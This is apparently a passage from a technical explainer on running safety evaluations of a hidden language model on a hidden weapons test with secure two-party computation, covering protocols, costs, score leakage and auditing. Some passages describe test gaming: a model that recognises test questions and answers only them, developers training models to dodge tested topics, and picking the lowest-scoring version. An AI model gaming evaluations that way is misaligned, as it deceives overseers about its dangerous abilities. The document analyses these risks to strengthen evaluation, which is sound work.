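Sigma, the system by Gupta and colleagues, uses such a comparison to find the sign of a masked number. In the ReLU example, the servers know the masked value, 6, and the dealer knows the mask, 9. Subtracting 9 modulo 16 is the same as adding 7, so the secret is $6 + 7$. Its leftmost binary digit, which is 1 for negative numbers, depends on the leftmost digits of 6 and 7 and on whether the other three digits produce a carry. They do if $6 + 7 \geq 8$, which is the same as 7 being greater than 1. The servers can compute the 1 from the masked value, and the dealer has hidden the 7 in a key, so the servers can use the comparison above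 to check for a carry. Here there is one, and because both leftmost digits are 0, it makes the sign digit 1. The secret is therefore negative, but the servers hold this result only as shares.

To finish the ReLU, Sigma's servers must still multiply the secret by the result, which takes another exchange. Boyle and colleagues avoid that exchange with a distributed comparison function, an FSS scheme that outputs $\beta$ for every input below $\alpha$ and zero otherwise. They use $\beta$ to encode the coefficients of a formula. The shifted ReLU in the example is $0 \cdot \hat{x} + 4$ where the secret is negative and $1 \cdot \hat{x} - 5$ elsewhere. At the masked value 6, the keys might give server 0 the coefficients 3 and 9 and server 1 the coefficients 13 and 11, which add up to 0 and 4 modulo 16. Server 0 computes $3 \cdot 6 + 9 = 27$, which is 11 modulo 16, and server 1 computes $13 \cdot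 6 + 11 = 89$, which is 9. These are the same output shares as before, and neither server knows which formula it has used.

Comparisons also make exact rescaling possible. To divide a secret by $2^f$ and drop the remainder, Sigma starts from

$$\left\lfloor \frac{x}{2^f} \right\rfloor = \left\lfloor \frac{\hat{x}}{2^f} \right\rfloor - \left\lfloor \frac{r}{2^f} \right\rfloor + 2^{n-f} \cdot \mathbf{1}\{\hat{x} < r\} - \mathbf{1}\{\hat{x}_0 < r_0\},$$

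where $\hat{x}_0$ and $r_0$ are the last $f$ binary digits of the masked value and the mask, and $\mathbf{1}\{\dots\}$ is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if not. For example, take $x = 35$ modulo 64, $f = 2$ and a mask of 50. The masked value is 21, and the formula gives $5 - 12 + 16 - 1 = 8$, the exact answer. The low-overhead method described earlier leaves out these corrections, which is why it sometimes fails badly. Sigma keeps the cost down by making sure that most values stay well inside the range. The comparison $\hat{x} < r$ then depends only on the leftmost digits of the two numbers, and the servers need an FSS key only for the last $f$ digits.

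### How Sigma handles GeLU, softmax and normalisation

GeLU, exponentials and square roots are curves that a few comparisons cannot reproduce, so Sigma uses lookup tables for them. For each lookup, the servers evaluate a point-function key at every position in the table, which gives them shares of a list with a single 1 in a secret position. They reorder the public table according to the masked value so that the 1 lines up with the right entry, then multiply the list and table entry by entry and add the products. The work doubles with every extra bit of input, and a table for all 50-bit numbers would be impractically large, so much of Sigma's design is about shrinking the tables.

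For GeLU, Gupta and colleagues start from ReLU, which is almost the same function except near zero, and use a table only for the difference between the two. The difference is the same for $x$ and $-x$ and rounds to zero when $|x|$ is at least 4, so the table only has to cover inputs from 0 to 4. Six binary digits after the point are precise enough, which gives 256 entries. For both 1 and $-1$, the entry is about 0.159, and subtracting it from ReLU gives the correct GeLU values of 0.841 and $-0.159$. The team tested every input between $-4$ and 4 and found a maximum error of 31 units in the last place, or about 0.008. Llama2 uses a similar function, SiLU, whose table has 1,024 entries.

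Before the lookup, the servers must test whether the number is positive and whether it lies inside the table's range. These tests take three comparisons. On graphics processors, Sigma performs all three with one key, evaluated at three points a fixed distance apart. This does not break the one-time rule, because all three comparisons concern the same secret. It takes more computation than using two keys, but a graphics processor computes so fast that it would otherwise be idle until keys arrived.

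Softmax begins by finding the largest number in the list, which the servers do like a knockout tournament, with 127 comparisons for 128 numbers. They then subtract every number from the largest and compute $e^{-z}$ for each difference $z$. The result rounds to zero when $z$ is 16 or more, so 16 binary digits of $z$ are enough. An exponential of a sum is a product of exponentials (for example, $e^{-5.3} = e^{-5.25} \cdot e^{-0.05}$), so Sigma looks up the first eight digits and the last eight digits in separate tables of 256 entries and multiplies the results. This takes about a hundredth of the computation that a single table of 65,536 entries would need. The final division uses another table, which can be fairly small because the sum of the exponentials is always between 1 and the length of the list.

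Normalisation needs $1/\sqrt{v}$, where $v$ may be very small or very large, so the servers cannot restrict $v$ to a narrow range. They convert $v$ to a 13-bit floating-point format, which stores a number's leading digits and the position of its binary point. A table of 8,192 entries covers every value in this format.

The approximations barely change overall accuracy compared with PyTorch, the standard software for running such models. On LAMBADA, a test of next-word prediction with 5,153 items, Llama2-7B scored 69.92% in Sigma and 70.17% in PyTorch, a difference of 13 items. Llama2-13B scored 72.99% in Sigma and 73.14% in PyTorch, and the two smaller GPT models did slightly better in Sigma.

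Sigma and PyTorch can produce different answers even when their total scores are similar. On one set of 408 items, the older model BERT-base scored 87.25% in Sigma and 84.31% in PyTorch, so at least 12 answers must have differed. Such differences matter more for the institute's weapons test than the LAMBADA scores suggest. A LAMBADA answer is one word, whereas an answer about a weapon may be hundreds of words long, and one different word early on can change everything after it. Before relying on a score, the company and the institute could run harmless prompts of the same kind through both the secure system and the ordinary model and compare the full answers.

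### A compiler for the protocols

Gupta and colleagues designed each of these protocols by hand. A different activation function requires a new protocol, and it is easy to make mistakes when designing one because masked values wrap around. FuseFSS, which Ma and colleagues published in June 2026, replaces this work with a compiler that translates a description of a function into a protocol.

The description divides the possible inputs into intervals and gives a simple polynomial for each interval, along with any yes-or-no tests the function needs. For ReLU, it would contain two intervals with the polynomials 0 and $x$. The compiler rewrites every test on the secret as tests on the masked value. To test whether $x$ is below a threshold $t$, it uses

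$$\mathbf{1}\{x < t\} = \mathbf{1}\{\hat{x} < \theta\} \oplus \mathbf{1}\{\hat{x} < r\} \oplus w,$$

where $\theta$ is $r + t$ modulo $2^n$, and $w$ is 1 if that addition wraps round. In the ReLU example, with $t = 8$ and $r = 9$, $\theta$ is 1 and $w$ is 1. The masked value 6 is not below 1 but is below 9, so the result is $0 \oplus 1 \oplus 1 = 0$. The secret is not below 8, which means that it is negative.

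Whatever the function, the servers then run at most two FSS evaluations. One makes all the comparisons together, and the other fetches shares of the coefficients for the interval that applies. After that, they evaluate the polynomial with Beaver triples and make any final adjustments, such as dropping digits to rescale.

The compiler also prevents a leak that is easy to overlook. Adding a mask shifts the intervals and may wrap one of them round, splitting it in two. With a mask of 9, the two intervals of ReLU become three pieces: 0, 1 to 8, and 9 to 15. With a mask of 0 or 8, there are only two. If the keys for two pieces were shorter, a server could tell from the length of its key that the mask was 0 or 8, and would then know that a masked value of 6 stood for either 6 or $-2$. FuseFSS therefore always pads the description to the larger number of pieces. In a test of one GeLU gate, the padding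 made evaluation almost four times slower.

Even with the padding, FuseFSS runs whole models somewhat faster than Sigma and needs smaller keys. Its accuracy stayed within 0.6 percentage points of PyTorch's on every task reported. Ma and colleagues also need only one general proof of correctness and security, whereas hand-made designs need a new proof for each function. That could make the system easier to check for two organisations that distrust each other, although a mistake in the compiler would affect every function it translates.

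FuseFSS handles only functions that take one number at a time. Finding the largest number in a list still needs a separate protocol, which took about half of the remaining time for softmax in the reported measurements. The proof assumes that both servers follow the protocol and that a dealer has already delivered the keys.

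## How would a safety test run, from hidden weights to a published score?

The idea of scoring a hidden model on a hidden test is older than today's language models. *Turning Lemons into Peaches using Secure Computation* (Buchsbaum, Gilad-Bachrach and Lindell, 2018) proposed it for buyers who want to check a product before they pay. It too starts from the Volkswagen scandal. Carmakers knew which driving conditions the official test covered, and regulators could try only a few of the endless possible ones. The paper proves that any finite test of an AI model has this weakness if the range of inputs is infinite. Its proof describes a model that looks up the test questions in a list, answers them correctly and gives a wrong answer to anything else. A seller needs to know the test questions to build such a model.

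Buchsbaum and colleagues considered three ways to keep the questions from the seller. The buyer could write a new test for every model, which is expensive. It could test all models on the same day, but sellers would then have to wait for the next date. The College Board does this with the SAT, an American university entrance exam, and needed only seven versions for 1.8 million students in 2017. Finally, the two sides could compute the score with secure multi-party computation, the general form of secure two-party computation, which would let the buyer reuse the same test. This would also protect the seller, because a buyer who cannot see the model cannot choose questions that it gets wrong.

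In their own small demonstration, three servers took 15.4 seconds to run 32 decision trees that predicted the return on a loan from 48 facts about the customer. Microsoft's *EzPC* describes a later trial of the company's secure computation software on a medical model. Researchers at Stanford had trained a model with 7 million weights to detect lung diseases in chest X-rays, and the imaging research centre CARING had 500 labelled X-rays of its own patients. The two groups scored the model on those X-rays in five days without sharing the model or the images.

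### TRUCE and its five settings

*TRUCE* (Rajore, Chandran and colleagues, 2024) applied the method to language models. The Microsoft Research India team wanted to prevent contamination because methods for detecting it afterwards are unreliable. Developers have not filled that gap with their own disclosures. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) found that none of 13 companies adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its tests.

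TRUCE is an open-source platform on which the owner of a model and the owner of a test can agree to an evaluation and publish the result on a leaderboard. It supports five settings:

| Setting | Who runs the model | Trust required |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's interface | Developer | The evaluator trusts the developer not to train on the test |
| Openly available model | Evaluator | Everyone else trusts the evaluator to run the test correctly |
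| Third party | An outside organisation | Both sides trust it with the model and the test |
| Secure enclave | A protected machine | Both sides trust the hardware |
| Secure two-party computation | Developer and evaluator, with one server each | None, according to Rajore and colleagues |

The result is the same in every setting. If $M$ is the architecture, $w$ the weights, $x_1, \dots, x_t$ the questions and $l_1, \dots, l_t$ the correct answers, the accuracy is

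$$\text{Acc} = \frac{1}{t}\sum_{i=1}^{t} z_i,$$

where $z_i$ is 1 if $M(w, x_i) = l_i$ and 0 if not. The two servers can compute any other agreed function of the answers in the same way.

The last entry in the table is overstated. Rajore and colleagues write that the parties can compute "without trusting any entity or each other", but they measured this setting with Sigma, which takes its keys from a trusted dealer. Their description of the set-up gives each side one machine and omits the dealer, although three of them also co-wrote the Sigma paper. If the dealer gave its random numbers to the developer, the developer could unmask the evaluator's questions. Rajore and colleagues do acknowledge that the fastest systems assume both sides follow the protocol. With Sigma, Llama2-7B took about 12 seconds per question, compared with 0.05 seconds on an ordinary machine.

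### One run in the direct arrangement

Suppose the institute has also written 1,000 multiple-choice questions about biological weapons, each with four options. The company runs one server and the institute runs the other.

The company and the institute first agree on the architecture, the number of questions, the length to which the institute will pad them, the scoring rule and who will receive the score. They should also agree on how many models the company may enter. In the enclave pilot by Trask and colleagues, code ran only after both sides had approved it, and each side could try its code on a dummy version of the other's model or test. The team concluded that legal agreements and code review now delay such evaluations more than computing does. A two-server evaluation would need much the same paperwork.

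Next, the company commits to its weights and the institute to its questions and answers. To commit to a file, its owner can add a long random string to it and publish a hash of the result, a short fingerprint that changes unpredictably if any part of the file changes. The owner cannot later produce a different file with the same hash. The random string stops anyone from guessing the contents and checking the guess. A commitment alone does not ensure that the owner enters the same file into the computation, so the owner must also prove this. *PrivaDE* (2025), a protocol for valuing a private dataset before its sale, combines commitments and such proofs with two-party scoring.

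The dealer then sends out the masks, triples and FSS keys, which it can make days ahead. The servers will also do the grading, so the institute receives masks for both its questions and their correct answers.

When the test begins, the two sides exchange their masked inputs. The company has to send its weights only once, because they are the same for every question. The servers work through the model layer by layer until they hold a masked score for each of the four options.

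The servers keep the output masked and grade it themselves, whereas in Sigma's normal use the party that asked the question would remove the mask and read the output. They find the option with the highest score, then check whether it is the correct one, which takes a single point-function key. Suppose they work modulo 16, the model has chosen option 3 and the mask is 9, so the servers see 12. The correct answer is also 3, with a mask of 14, so they see 17, which is 1 modulo 16. The masked values differ by 11, and so do the masks, since $9 - 14 = -5$, which is 11 modulo 16. The dealer has hidden that difference in the key, so evaluating the key gives the servers shares of 1. If the correct answer had been option 2, the masked values would have differed by 12 and the servers would have received shares of 0.

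Each server adds up its 1,000 shares, and the two servers exchange their masked totals. Whoever holds the mask for the total subtracts it to get the score. Publishing the score with both commitments ties it to a specific model and version of the test without revealing either.

### What the architecture gives away

The institute and the dealer must know the model's architecture, including the sizes of its matrices, so both can work out how many weights it has. The public need not know the architecture. A common estimate of the number of weights in a standard language model is twelve times the number of layers times the square of the width, where the width is how many numbers represent each token. Llama2-7B has 32 layers and a width of 4,096, which gives 6.4 billion weights.

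Leading developers have kept these figures secret. OpenAI's report on GPT-4 withholds the architecture, "including model size", citing competition and safety. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) quotes that report and a similar statement from Google about PaLM-2. The number of weights and the amount of training data are the two main figures needed to estimate how much computing went into training. Wan and colleagues list training data and training compute among the subjects on which companies disclose least.

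A developer could hide some of this. Most language models add each layer's result to what came before, so a layer whose final weights are all zero changes nothing. Masked zeros look like any other masked numbers, so the company could add dummy layers to conceal the model's true depth. However, the servers would have to do as much computation for a dummy layer as for a real one. A confidentiality agreement with the institute and the dealer would avoid that extra computation, but the company would again have to trust other organisations with a secret, though a much less valuable one than the weights.

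### Which safety tests fit

Multiple-choice questions fit best, because the servers can run the model once per question and grade the result with a few comparisons. Likelihood tests, in which the evaluator supplies a complete answer and measures the probability the model assigns to it, work almost as well. The servers can process the question and answer together in one pass, then add up the log probabilities of the answer's tokens. Gupta and colleagues tested Sigma on closely related tasks, classification and next-word prediction.

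However, a single pass may underestimate a current model's abilities, because leading models now usually write out long reasoning before they answer, and a model that must choose an option immediately cannot do so. In a test of dangerous abilities, this error would make the model look safer than it is.

Free-text answers allow such reasoning but take far more work. The model produces one token at a time, and each depends on all the earlier ones, so a reply of 500 tokens needs 500 passes in sequence. *CryptoGen* (2026), which describes a system for private text generation, calls this "qualitatively harder" than classification. To avoid repeating work, the servers must keep intermediate results for every earlier token, so storage grows with the reply. The dealer must prepare keys for the longest reply allowed. Models also normally choose each token partly at random, so the servers need either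 hidden random numbers or a rule that always picks the most likely token. Always picking the most likely token may make the tested model behave differently from the product.

The next step is to mark the replies. A second language model could do this inside the computation by comparing each reply with the expert answer. Nobody would see the replies, but the servers would have to run another large model, and no person could notice when it marked a reply wrongly, so the institute would have to check the grading model beforehand on replies from openly available models. The other option is to reveal the replies to the institute alone. In the enclave pilot, staff of the evaluation institute AVERI decrypted and judged the answers themselves. This seems better for the weapons test, since the institute already employs people who can judge whether an answer would help an attacker.

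In adaptive red-teaming, testers look for ways around a model's safeguards and write each prompt after reading the previous reply. They can do this with two servers if the institute sees the replies, because the keys depend on a prompt's length and not on its content. But the dealer must supply keys for as many prompts as the testers might need, and the testers must wait for every reply. The company cannot see the prompts, so it would probably insist on limiting their number.

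This setup is least suited to testing agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools such as a web browser or a command line. Ordinary software cannot execute a masked command, but the institute could run the tools on its own isolated machines, reading each command and sending the result back as a masked prompt. Each step would then add to the text the servers must process, and a single task may take hundreds of steps. Commands that reach an outside website or a service run by the company would also expose part of the test.

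### What a score reveals about the test

A protocol can keep everything secret except its output, so the parties also need to limit what the output reveals. The number of correct answers to 1,000 questions has 1,001 possible values, so it reveals at most $\log_2 1001 \approx 10$ bits of information, as much as the answers to ten yes-or-no questions. The parties can reduce this to one bit by releasing only whether the accuracy is above 70%, as the servers do in Microsoft's example.

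The company could learn more about the test from repeated scores. It could remove its model's knowledge of one toxin, enter the model again and see how far the score fell, which would indicate roughly how many questions depend on that toxin. After a series of such trials, it could train the model to refuse questions on exactly the topics the test covers. If the company received a separate mark for every question, each run would yield up to 1,000 bits, and the company would see which marks changed together, though it still would not have the questions' wording.

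A developer that learns nothing about the questions can still benefit by entering many versions of a model and publishing the most favourable score. Trask and colleagues cite a case in which one leading developer tested 27 private versions on Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote on models' answers, and then published the top scorer. In a test of dangerous abilities, the most favourable score is the lowest. If 27 equally capable versions each had a 50% chance of answering any question correctly, independently of one another, their lowest score would average about 47% on 1,000 questions and about 44% on 300. Real versions of one model make many of the same mistakes, so the effect would be smaller.

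Buchsbaum and colleagues proposed a rule for limiting what repeated tests reveal. The servers add random noise to each score and announce only whether the result is above a pass mark. A model close to the mark may get either verdict, but one far from it will almost certainly get the correct one. The researchers proved that $n$ test questions are then enough to test roughly $n^2$ models, even if the developer designs each model in response to the earlier verdicts.

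The theorem's formulas require about six million questions to guarantee correct verdicts on every model at least 10 percentage points from the pass mark, with 90% confidence over the whole series. Proofs of this kind usually overstate the number needed, but the institute has only 1,000 questions and a few hundred prompts. It would do better to limit the company to one entry for each model it intends to release, with a commitment made in advance, and to replace some of the questions after each use.

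### What the answers reveal about the model

A published test score reveals almost nothing about the weights, but the model's full outputs can reveal some of them exactly. Before a language model chooses a token, it computes a number called a logit for every token in its vocabulary by multiplying a list of $h$ numbers, where $h$ is the model's width, by a final matrix of weights. LLaMA's smallest version, for example, turns 4,096 numbers into 32,000 logits, so every list of logits it produces is a combination of the same 4,096 patterns.

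Carlini and colleagues turned this into an attack. They sent a model many random prompts, collected the lists of scores and counted the independent patterns in them. For Pythia-1.4B, an open model with a width of 2,048, the count stopped rising after about 2,048 prompts. The same calculation recovers the last matrix, apart from an unknown $h \times h$ matrix that multiplies it. They extracted this last matrix from two of OpenAI's older commercial models, ada and babbage, for less than $20, even though they had to reconstruct the full lists of scores, which OpenAI's interface did not show. OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces in response.

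The attack recovers only the last layer, which holds about 2% of the weights in a 7-billion-weight LLaMA. But it did recover real weights from commercial systems, not only from the very simple networks that Gupta and colleagues mention. *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (2026) goes a little further, describing how the same data can reveal whether there is a bottleneck one layer deeper, where the model compresses its information into fewer numbers.

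A safety test could easily give the institute enough data for this attack. If the servers revealed the full list of scores at every token, 1,000 prompts of 100 tokens would produce 100,000 lists, and the attack needs only slightly more than 4,096 for a model with a width of 4,096. The company should agree to reveal only the chosen tokens, or only a total likelihood for each answer.

Even plain-text replies can help someone train another model to imitate the original. A few hundred would help only a little, and customers can collect many more through the company's ordinary interface. Replies from a version without safety training are more sensitive because customers cannot get them.

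### Auditing a hidden test

The company has to accept a score on questions that it cannot read, and the public has to accept it too. An institute could write ambiguous questions or mark correct answers as wrong, through carelessness or to make a model look dangerous. Rajore and colleagues suggest that an independent auditor check a random sample. The auditor picks question numbers at random, the institute reveals those questions with their answers, and the auditor decides whether each is good. If fewer than 95% of the questions are good, the probability that 100 random ones all pass is below

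$$0.95^{100} \approx 0.006,$$

or 0.6%. This is the chance that a test below the 95% standard gets through, which is different from the chance that a test that got through is below standard.

The method reveals 100 questions to the auditor, which is a tenth of the multiple-choice test but would be a third of a set of 300 free-text prompts. A small test needs somewhat fewer checks, because each good prompt the auditor rules out makes the remaining bad ones easier to find. For 300 prompts, about 80 checks give the same 0.6%. The institute could retire the revealed prompts or choose an auditor with clearance to read them.

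The institute must publish a separate commitment to each question before the auditor picks which ones to check, and then open only those. Otherwise, a dishonest institute could wait to learn the auditor's picks and then write good questions to match. Even with these commitments, it could pass the audit with one test and use another on the company's model. Rajore and colleagues therefore have the institute give the company the same commitments and prove during the evaluation, without revealing the questions, that it is using the test it committed to.

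Some checks need no human reader. The servers can compute any agreed audit function on the hidden questions and show the auditor only whether the test passed. They could look for duplicate questions or check that the correct answers are spread evenly over the four options. An expert still has to judge whether the answer to a specialist question about a pathogen is correct.

Checking questions one at a time also reveals little about the choice of questions. Every question could be sound, and the test could still omit the most dangerous part of the subject. An auditor who reads 100 random questions can at least see what they cover, and a topic that makes up 5% of the test has a better than 99% chance of appearing among them.

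## What does it cost in time, traffic and keys?

Gupta and colleagues measured Sigma in 2024 on two machines, each with one A6000 graphics processor and a terabyte of main memory. A local network between them carried 9.4 gigabits (about 1.2 gigabytes) per second. Each run was a single pass through the model with a 128-token prompt, enough to choose one token or answer one multiple-choice question.

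| Model | Weights | Online time | Traffic between servers | Keys per server | Time to make keys | Time to send keys |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 124 million | 1.5 s | 0.8 GB | 14 GB | 1.3 s | 12 s |
| GPT-Neo | 1.3 billion | 7.2 s | 4.0 GB | 76 GB | 6.2 s | 65 s |
| Llama2-7B | 7 billion | 23 s | 12 GB | 255 GB | 20 s | 217 s |
| Llama2-13B | 13 billion | 38 s | 19 GB | 419 GB | 41 s | 357 s |

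"Keys" in this table means everything the dealer sends, including shares of masks and triples. For Llama2-7B, that is 21 times as much data as the servers send each other, and sending it takes nine times as long as the computation. The sending times are the key size divided by the network speed, with each server assumed to have its own full-speed connection to the dealer.

Sigma is much faster than CrypTen when only online time is counted. With the time to make and send its keys included, Sigma is only 1.1 to 4.1 times faster than CrypTen's online phase alone, on the models that both could run. CrypTen's developers did not report how long its preprocessing takes.

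The keys slow down the online phase too. The keys for Llama2-7B are far too large for the graphics processor's 46 GB of memory, so the machine copies them from main memory as it works. On BERT-large, a model with 330 million weights, this copying took half the running time, and messages between the servers took 28%.

Putting the servers far apart adds much more time. One pass through Llama2-7B took 5.7 minutes over a simulated wide-area network with a bandwidth of 305 megabits per second and a 60-millisecond round trip. Sending the keys for that pass over the same connection would take nearly two hours. The company and the institute would therefore want a fast private link between their servers, and another from each server to the dealer.

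Time and traffic grow faster than prompt length because softmax processes a list for each token, and each list has an entry for every token. When Gupta and colleagues lengthened GPT-2's input 16-fold, from 64 to 1,024 tokens, the online time rose 25-fold, from 0.86 to 21 seconds, and traffic rose 43-fold, from 0.37 to 16 GB.

### A test with 5,153 questions

Rajore and colleagues timed Sigma for TRUCE on newer H100 processors with a 24-gigabit connection, averaging over ten prompts of 100 tokens each. The first and third columns below show their figures for Llama2-7B on LAMBADA, the next-word test with 5,153 items. The second column is the time per item multiplied by the number of items.

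| Method | Time per item | Time for the whole test | Traffic for the whole test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary machine | 0.053 s | 273 s | 26 GB |
| Secure enclave | 0.054 s | 276 s | 26 GB |
| Two servers with Sigma | 12.3 s | 18 hours | 199,000 GB |

The enclave added about 1% to the running time, while two-server computation took 232 times as long as the ordinary run. Gupta and colleagues had reported a 73-fold gap on the older processors, at 27 seconds against 0.37. The H100 made the ordinary run about seven times faster but the secure run only about twice as fast, probably because the secure run spends so much time moving data. Faster processors alone may therefore widen the gap.

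The 12.3 seconds cannot include delivery of the dealer's keys. Even at 24 gigabits per second, the 255 GB of keys for a 128-token prompt would take 85 seconds to arrive, and the keys for a 100-token prompt would still take longer than 12.3 seconds. The traffic of 39 GB per item is also too small to include the keys. But it is three times what Gupta and colleagues measured for a slightly longer prompt, and the reason for the difference is unclear.

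Each server also needs 255 GB of keys per item, or 1.3 petabytes (1.3 million gigabytes) for 5,153 items. The dealer would need about 29 hours to make the keys and 13 days to send them at 9.4 gigabits per second, or 5 days at 24 gigabits per second. These estimates are good only to an order of magnitude, because they combine key sizes from one study with timings from another that used different machines and shorter prompts.

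The dealer can send keys while the test is running, but then the servers would sit idle more than 90% of the time. If it sends them all in advance, each server has to store 1.3 petabytes of keys. Special hardware beside each server could make the keys there and avoid the delivery, but this requires trusting the hardware.

The institute's 1,000 multiple-choice questions would be more manageable. If each question fits into 128 tokens, the servers would need three to six hours online, depending on the processors. Each server would also need 255 terabytes of keys, which the dealer could send in two and a half days. That is slow but feasible for a test that a company takes once per model.

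### Written answers

A model runs one pass for each new token in a written answer. If it stores the results for earlier tokens in a key-value cache (these "keys" are unrelated to FSS keys), each pass after the first processes only the newest token. According to *An Efficient Private GPT Never Autoregressively Decodes* (2025), these later passes still account for most of the computing time in secure text generation.

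Gupta and colleagues did not time Sigma on whole answers, but later measurements allow an estimate. Ma and colleagues ran Sigma on LLaMA-7B, the predecessor of Llama2-7B, with 16, 32 and 64 tokens. The keys took up 72, 96 and 146 GB. A curve through these three points gives, for a prompt of $n$ tokens,

$$\text{key size} \approx 48 + 1.44\,n + 0.0014\,n^2 \ \text{GB}.$$

The formula gives 255 GB for 128 tokens, the same figure Gupta and colleagues reported two years earlier, so it is probably reliable for prompts of about this length.

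The first term matters most for written answers, because the servers need those 48 GB even for a single token. This data probably consists of shares of the masks on the weights, which every matrix product requires. The same calculation for the slightly larger LLaMA-3.1-8B gives 57 GB, and both figures are about 7 bytes per weight. Online time follows a similar pattern, with a pass on Ma's machines taking about 4.5 seconds plus a tenth of a second per token.

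Suppose the institute has 300 prompts of 128 tokens and wants a 200-token answer to each. The cost depends heavily on how the servers organise the work:

| Method | Keys per server | Time to send keys at 9.4 Gbit/s | Online time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reprocess the whole text for every new token | 27 petabytes | 9 months | 20 days |
| Use a cache, one prompt at a time | 3 petabytes | 1 month | 3 days |
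| Use a cache, all 300 prompts together | 0.2 petabytes | 2 days | 3 to 4 hours |

In the last row, each pass produces one new token for all 300 answers, so the prompts share the fixed overhead of the weights. This is safe because the weights are the same secret values for every prompt, and each mask still hides only one value. Nobody has measured any of these three cases with Sigma. The estimates leave out the work of choosing each token and assume that a token takes the same resources in a large batch as in a single prompt.

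Batching would not work as well for adaptive red-teaming, where a tester must read one reply before writing the next prompt. Generating a single 200-token answer with a cache would take about 15 minutes online and 10 terabytes of keys. A system that kept the weight masks from one pass to the next could cut the keys to well under a terabyte, but the tester would still wait several minutes for each reply.

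Long reasoning is a bigger obstacle. If a model writes 5,000 tokens before answering, it needs about 280 terabytes of keys even with a cache, and sending them would take nearly three days. Most of that is the 48 GB for the weights in every pass. If the system kept the weight masks from one pass to the next, the last term of the formula would dominate, and the answer would still need about 40 terabytes, which would take ten hours to send. These estimates apply the formula to lengths far beyond any that anyone has measured, but the squared term clearly comes from softmax, so the total key size is unlikely to be much lower without a different way of computing attention (the step in which a model relates each token to the earlier ones).

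*CryptoGen* builds a secure cache into a different kind of system, one that combines secret sharing with homomorphic encryption (a way to calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them). For inputs of 128 to 512 tokens, it produced each token 4.4 to 7.6 times faster than earlier systems without such a cache, and the advantage grew with length.

*PermLLM* (2024) describes running ChatGLM-6B, which has 6 billion weights, over a wide-area network within 3 seconds per token, compared with several minutes for earlier methods. To save time, it evaluates the difficult functions on randomly shuffled values. Shuffling hides the order of the values but not the values themselves, so it protects them less than masking does.

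### Gains since 2024

FuseFSS, the compiler by Ma and colleagues, ran BERT and GPT models with up to 1.3 billion weights 1.24 to 1.50 times as fast as Sigma, with keys 20% to 24% smaller. On the two LLaMA models, which have 7 and 8 billion weights, it was only 1.05 to 1.22 times as fast and its keys were 4% to 9% smaller.

This is because FuseFSS improves activation functions and rescaling but not matrix products. Its LLaMA-7B measurements follow the same kind of curve as Sigma's, with the same 48 GB at the start. That suggests these runs hid the weights, although the paper treats weights as public by default. The saving might be around 10% for the institute's multiple-choice test, where prompts are longer and the fixed part matters less.

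Zhao and Fang (2026), in *Secure Outlier-Aware Large Language Model Inference*, reduce the servers' work by controlling where extremely large values appear inside the model. Most values stay within a narrow range, but a few are extremely large, and the servers need more demanding approximations to cover both. In Llama2-7B, the extreme values appear mainly where the text first contains certain tokens, such as a full stop or a line break. Zhao and Fang put those tokens in front of every prompt, which confines the extreme values to known positions.

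The servers also skip the full search for the largest number in each softmax list and compare only four likely positions, which contain the true maximum in more than 90% of cases. With 512 tokens, these changes nearly doubled the speed of Llama2-7B in a system that uses secret sharing and a dealer. Zhao and Fang also report shorter online times and smaller keys with function secret sharing. In a safety test, the company and the institute would have to agree that a model with extra tokens before every prompt still behaves like the product.

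A much larger gain comes from giving up secrecy for the weights. *Private and Verifiable Outsourcing of Open-Weight LLM Inference* (Gupta, Katz and Miers, 2026) describes a two-server protocol that is 11 to 14 times faster than Sigma and can run Llama 2-70B. It hides a client's prompts and lets the client check the result, but it works only for models whose weights are public. An evaluator could use it to test an open model on rented machines, but it would not help the company in the example, which wants to keep its weights secret.

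All the Sigma and FuseFSS figures assume that both servers follow the protocol, and protection against cheating costs extra.

### How far is this from a leading model?

Many of the strongest open models are mixture-of-experts models. Each layer contains many alternative blocks, called experts, and a small router picks a few of them for each token, so the model uses only a fraction of its weights at a time. Secure computation can lose that saving because the router's choices depend on the prompt.

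*CryptoMoE* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) found that two experts in one layer of DeepSeekMoE handled mathematical questions especially often. If the company's server could see which experts were active, it could learn something about the subject of the institute's questions. The simplest remedy is to run every expert on every token and discard the unwanted results. In QWenMoE, which normally uses 4 of 60 experts, this multiplies the experts' computation by 15.

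Zhou and colleagues instead give every expert the same number of tokens. If the router sends an expert too few, the system adds dummy tokens. If it sends too many, the expert processes only those the router scored highest. On three models with up to 16.4 billion weights, this was 2.8 to 3.5 times faster than running all the experts, and the models kept 99.2% of their accuracy on average. Skipping some tokens makes the tested model slightly different from the original.

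The method also needs many tokens at once. If a pass contains only one token, giving every expert an equal share means running all 60. Processing the institute's 300 prompts together would solve this, because each expert would then receive 20 tokens.

*SecMoE* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) instead fetches the chosen expert's weights in encrypted form, without revealing the choice, and then runs only that expert. A model with 7 billion weights and 128 experts per layer took 12.1 minutes to process eight tokens on a local network, compared with 32.3 minutes for an earlier system, BumbleBee. Neither *SecMoE* nor *CryptoMoE* uses function secret sharing or a dealer, and the 12.1 minutes include all preprocessing, so the figure is not comparable with Sigma's online times.

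The largest models run with hidden weights in these experiments are Llama2-13B, on Sigma, and the 16.4-billion-weight version of DeepSeekMoE. Leading companies rarely publish the size of their closed models, but some open ones give an idea of the scale. DeepSeek-V3, from December 2024, has 671 billion weights and uses about 37 billion of them for each token, according to the blog post *Mixture-of-Experts*. In total weights, it is 41 times the size of the DeepSeekMoE model and 52 times the size of Llama2-13B. Shen and colleagues put the gap between existing secure systems and practical models at up to a hundredfold.

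At 7 bytes per weight, the weight masks for a model as large as DeepSeek-V3 would take up 4.7 terabytes for each server, which the dealer could send in a little over an hour. The masked weights, stored as 64-bit numbers, would take up another 5.4 terabytes, more than five times the main memory of the machines that ran Sigma, so each server would have to be a cluster of machines. All the prompts in a batch could use the same masks and masked weights, but the keys for activations and softmax would add to these totals. No published experiment has used function secret sharing with hidden weights at anything near this size.

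## What is exposed if the dealer or a server colludes?

If the dealer colludes with either server, the two can read everything the masks were hiding. Both servers see every masked value and the dealer knows every mask, so recovering a secret takes one subtraction:

$$x = \hat{x} - r.$$

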